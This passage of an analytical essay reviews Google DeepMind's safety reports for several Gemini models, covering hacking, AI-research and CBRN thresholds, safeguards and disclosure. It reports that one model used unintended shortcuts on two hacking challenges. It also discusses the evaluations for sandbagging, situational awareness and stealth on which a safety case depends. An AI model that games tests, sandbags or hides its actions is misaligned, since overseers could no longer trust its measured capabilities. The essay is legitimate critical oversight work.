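There is no known public reply to AI Safety Claims from Google DeepMind or its staff. The company's later documents supply some of what Stein-Perlman asked for, but none gives a numerical threshold for hacking or AI research.

| Document | Thresholds | Human comparison | Elicitation |
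|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 | No numbers | Difficulty labels for hacking; human scores for AI research | Very little for hacking |
| Gemini 2.5 technical report, June 2025 | No numbers, but AI research threshold set above human level | As in the card | Tools, attempts and time limits |
| Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | No numbers | As in the card | Tools and attempts in more detail |
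| Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | No numbers | Human reference score for AI research | Refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report |

The Gemini 3 Pro report is the most informative of these about elicitation. Google DeepMind gave the model 75 attempts at each hacking challenge, more steps per attempt than earlier models had, and extra tools, including web search. It warned that these changes prevent a strict comparison between models, and said it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the tests uniform, which is the right priority for a safety test.

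Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. In May, Google had based its conclusion on Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures at these challenges. It could no longer make that argument and now relied on 13 new, harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and Google concluded that the model had crossed the alert threshold but not reached the CCL.

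A company that introduces a harder test whenever a model passes the old one could indefinitely postpone finding that a model has reached the CCL. The new test was probably justified here, because Google said it had expected the old challenges to become too easy, and the complete attacks in the new test are closer to the harm it worries about. Google also explained that it relates scores to harm by studying more than ten major cyberattacks, asking experts to estimate the cost of each stage, and considering how far AI could reduce that cost. But it did not publish the estimates. Version 3.0 of its framework had also replaced the tenfold cost reduction in the definition of the CCL with "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is harder for an outsider to check.

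The AI research scores have since passed the human reference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench and that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computation for hard problems. On the task of speeding up a script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold. If the threshold has not changed, it must be higher than 1.27, but readers cannot tell how much higher.

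Google also looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading some transcripts by hand. It found several cases in which the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which the model deliberately underperformed. The model solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges that Google now used. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its stealth results stayed about the same.

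Google's safety case requires a model to lack only one of the two abilities, situational awareness or stealth. It can therefore still hold if situational awareness improves, as long as the model remains bad at hiding its actions. But it then depends on the claim that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, a premise that Barrett and colleagues found poorly supported.

Google published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro than about Gemini 3 Pro. For hacking, Google DeepMind gave no scores and reported only that the newer model was more capable and had crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that readers got a quick summary of the framework tests and no details. In late July 2026, the only full safety report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page was the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

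## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think: the claims about biological and chemical weapons

Between May and August 2025, Google changed its argument for why Gemini would not help someone cause mass casualties. Google concluded in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that the model had not reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had reached the CCL, so it relied on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Google had not published enough evidence for either argument.

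### Google's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the May card, Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages of some routes to a weapon and gave "incremental uplift" over searching public sources. But Google found that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", meaning the steps that are both difficult and essential.

This reason does not quite match the CCL, which requires only a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. A model could give that much help without getting the attacker completely through every difficult step. Google added that users could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. But the baseline for the CCL is an attacker with no generative AI, so any help that Gemini 2.0 already gave still counts. The overlap with Gemini 2.0 is reassuring only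 if Google was right that Gemini 2.0 was well below the CCL.

Google used two kinds of test. The first consisted of six sets of multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks:

- **Virology Capabilities Test (one set, in an early version):** troubleshooting laboratory protocols, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- **LAB-Bench (three sets):** research skills such as working with protocols and DNA sequences, from the research organisation FutureHouse.
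- **Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (two sets):** hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry.

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every earlier Gemini model on all six. In the second kind of test, specialists asked the model open-ended questions about separate steps towards a weapon and judged how accurate, complete and usable its answers were. These questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google left chemical weapons to outside testers.

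Google's conclusion has to rest mainly on the open-ended questions. Google described the knowledge in the multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score would have been reassuring, but a high score proves little either way. In its summary of results, Google based the finding on "qualitative assessment", but it published only a few sentences about what the specialists found. They judged some answers precise and "potentially actionable", though the model did not get through all the key steps. Google did not say how many questions or specialists it used, or how the specialists' judgments led to a decision.

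In the June technical report, Google gave some further support for its conclusion. An outside team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with limited time and resources, and used the model to draw up a plan. They found that the model's output was often accurate, but that its steps were "too broad and high level" to enable a malicious actor. This exercise is closer to the real threat than a multiple-choice test. However, Google did not publish the grades for the plans, and the testers used the May preview instead of the final model.

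### The missing human comparison

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that Google had shared only the six multiple-choice results and had not compared them with human performance or said what would change its mind. He could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, safe even if it was stronger, or both.

Stein-Perlman was right about the human comparison. Google's chart of the six results, in both the May card and the technical report, compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, and the accompanying text gives no human scores. The Future of Life Institute appears to contradict him in a July 2025 table of companies' safety evaluations, which credited Google's CBRN section with "AI (& human) baselines". The institute may have been thinking of human scores that other researchers had published for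 the same benchmarks.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added those published scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of the experts' scores. Expert performance can serve as a natural threshold, because a model that scores below it probably lacks the relevant knowledge. Google could not have made that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but readers could not tell this from its chart.

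One of the six comparisons is unfair to the humans. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to choose only one. This difference greatly affects scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer and 44% when it had to pick out every correct one, although the question sets also differed slightly.

Reed and two colleagues also assessed the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 against STREAM, a checklist they had all helped to write for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Google's report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 11 of 20 for OpenAI's. However, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. STREAM came out after all three reports, and it does not cover red-teaming,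 in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

None of the three companies stated what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, so Stein-Perlman's complaint on this point is valid, but it applies to the whole industry. The missing human scores are a failing more specific to Google DeepMind, since both Anthropic and OpenAI reported such scores for the virology test.

### What the benchmarks can show

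Beating experts on these tests does not show that a model is dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests on behalf of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they concluded that a poor score is good evidence of low risk, but a good score is "highly ambiguous".

AI Safety Claims considered the virology test the most informative of the three benchmarks. It covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The other two benchmarks are less relevant to the threat. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resemble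 science quiz questions.

None of these tests measures hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. Ho and Berg thought that the sceptics might be overstating the importance of such skill, and that some people already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the companies' tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make such weapons, but that the possibility is hard to rule out.

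They also calculated that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic. Google's figure is four evaluations out of five, apparently counting the three parts of LAB-Bench as one. Counting them separately would make it six out of seven. The more important problem is that Google published scores only for the benchmarks, which could not settle the question, and gave almost no detail about the remaining evaluation, on which its conclusion depended.

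### Deep Think and the change of argument

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025, states that the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the early warning threshold. The results table's entry for the CCL is "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached; proactive mitigations in place". Google later wrote in the card that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL.

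Google had added a new test in which eight internal and seven external experts tried to get help from the model in specific attack scenarios. They then estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that it gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google cited this test and the model's general capabilities as the main reason for its finding. It did not publish the estimates.

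The results on the older open-ended questions had barely changed. In August, Google again reported that the model did not consistently or completely enable progress through all the key steps. Google had given this limitation in May as its reason for concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL, but it could not determine whether Deep Think was also below it.

Deep Think was a stronger model, so the different verdict may be correct. But Google also said its evaluation process had become better at identifying significant uplift, so some of the change may come from better testing. Google has not said whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have crossed the early warning threshold under the same expert exercise. This gives some support to Stein-Perlman's view that the May evidence was too weak to justify its conclusion.

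Stein-Perlman explained in August that if a model may have dangerous capabilities, the company must stop extremists from misusing it through the company's own service. It must also stop them from obtaining the weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Under the new position, Google had to show that its safeguards were adequate instead of showing that the model's capabilities were limited.

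Google said an internal safety case showed that its safeguards addressed the risks it had identified, and that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed this case before launch. It did not publish the safety case. In the card, it described these measures:

- **Blocking:** interventions in the model and the surrounding system to prevent dangerous answers, combined with limits on how much people can use the model.
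- **Monitoring:** automated review of usage, followed by human review of whatever the system flags, including by CBRN specialists.
- **Enforcement:** restricting or closing the accounts of people who seriously misuse the model.
- **Testing:** continual attempts by red teams to get past the safeguards.
- **Security:** protection of the weights in line with level 2 on RAND's five-level scale.

Google argued that developing a CBRN weapon takes a long time and many interactions with the model, which gives Google more chances to detect an attempt. This is a good reason to monitor usage as well as block individual answers. The argument does not apply to stolen weights, so it also depends on Google's security.

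### The August 2025 verdict

Stein-Perlman wrote that Google had included "almost no information" about its safeguards against misuse. He complained that it had not even said whether it used classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) to block bad outputs, let alone how well they worked. His criticism is a little harsh about monitoring, which Google described in outline, but fair about effectiveness, which matters more. Google said that red teams tested the safeguards, but not how often they succeeded or what standard the safeguards had to meet.

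On security, he found Google's claim to have reached level 2 "totally credible", although Google had not justified it. But he thought level 2 was too low and that current models needed level 3, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them or let them spread. Google was following its own framework, which recommends level 2 for this CCL, so his objection was to the framework itself. He considered even level 3 a compromise. He believed only level 5 would assure safety, but he did not think one company should adopt it alone and risk falling behind less careful rivals.

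Google's framework also allows for this kind of competitive pressure. The company describes its security levels and other measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

He called Google's plan for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) a "good abstract plan", but he did not find it credible without more detail, especially since Google had disclosed so little about its existing safeguards. He considered misalignment and the theft of model weights much larger problems than misuse through a company's own service. On that ranking, Google's silence about blocking and monitoring matters mostly as a sign of how open it will be about harder problems.

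He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable outlines of their safeguards against misuse and decent evidence that they worked, though neither had made a complete safety case. Anthropic's account was fuller, and the Future of Life Institute lists a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. On security, Anthropic claimed protection against organised cybercrime groups but excluded many insiders from that claim, while OpenAI said nothing substantive.

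### What Google could disclose safely

Google had a legitimate reason to withhold some of its evidence. It said in the Deep Think card that it was keeping the details of its threat models secret to prevent misuse. An attacker could use a list of the steps that most often stop attackers, with notes on where Gemini helps, or a detailed account of how the safeguards fail.

But Ho and Berg doubted that this concern explains everything companies leave out. They pointed to omitted facts that seem harmless to disclose, such as the range of possible scores on a test, the kind of elicitation used and who did the red-teaming. The human scores missing from Google's chart are an even clearer case, because other researchers had already published them.

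For sensitive material, Reed and colleagues proposed two compromises. A company can publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. It can also give full details of its testing to an independent organisation, which then states publicly whether the work followed good practice. They also asked companies to publish in advance what pattern of results would suggest a higher level of risk. They accepted that expert judgment is hard to reduce to fixed rules, so companies would not have to treat the published pattern as binding.

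Google could apply the same approach to its expert exercises. It could report how many questions it asked, how closely the graders agreed and the range of their uplift estimates, without naming a scenario or a weapon. It has already disclosed that experts found substantial uplift, so a range would tell attackers little more. An outside organisation could confirm that Google's safeguards met a stated standard without revealing which attempts to bypass them had succeeded. Anthropic's report suggests that a company can publish a good deal about its safeguards, though it does not prove that every detail in such a report is harmless.

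### What Google disclosed about Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind answered the question about Deep Think in its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, writing that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe the analysis or explain what had resolved its earlier doubt.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning threshold | Not reached | Reached | Not reached, under a revised framework |
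| CCL | Not reached | Not ruled out at launch, later judged not reached | Not reached |
| Google's main expert testing | Open-ended questions | Open-ended questions and red-teaming by 15 experts | Open-ended questions and red-teaming against a written web baseline |
| Human scores on benchmarks | None | None | None |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on the virology test, yet Google placed it below a warning threshold that Deep Think had crossed. Google had changed the CCL's definition in between. The CCL now covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" and, like the revised hacking CCL, depends on the additional severe harm expected. Google called the revised framework better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true because general scientific ability is a poor measure of danger. But Google did not report how Deep Think would score under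 the new definition, so readers cannot tell whether the different result reflects the new definition or a real difference between the models.

The new report does give a better account of the expert testing. For each stage of a scenario, Google summarized what someone could find on the internet alone, and experts tried to get more than that from the model. They covered all four kinds of weapon, including chemical ones, and found minimal uplift, mostly time saved. The model's answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that wasn't already on the web. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model could save trained users time, but gave less experienced users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

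Google also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped fund. The trial compared the physical laboratory work of novices who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with that of novices who had only the internet. This addresses the sceptics' objection about bench skills more directly than any question-and-answer test. The trial could also be the best evidence on the disputed claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google gave no figures from it. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials may overstate the danger by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would lack, or understate it by giving participants too little time.

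Google also said that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it treats the model as if it had and adds safeguards. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but Google still did not say what evidence is enough to rule a CCL out. It described the decision as "holistic" and "expert-led".

Google DeepMind kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It disclosed that these may include filters on users' requests and additional training. It also said the model should refuse concrete help with an attack but may give the kind of general information found in textbooks. Google again reported internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards but gave no results. It listed types of security measures, such as access management and threat detection, but did not state which RAND level they meet.
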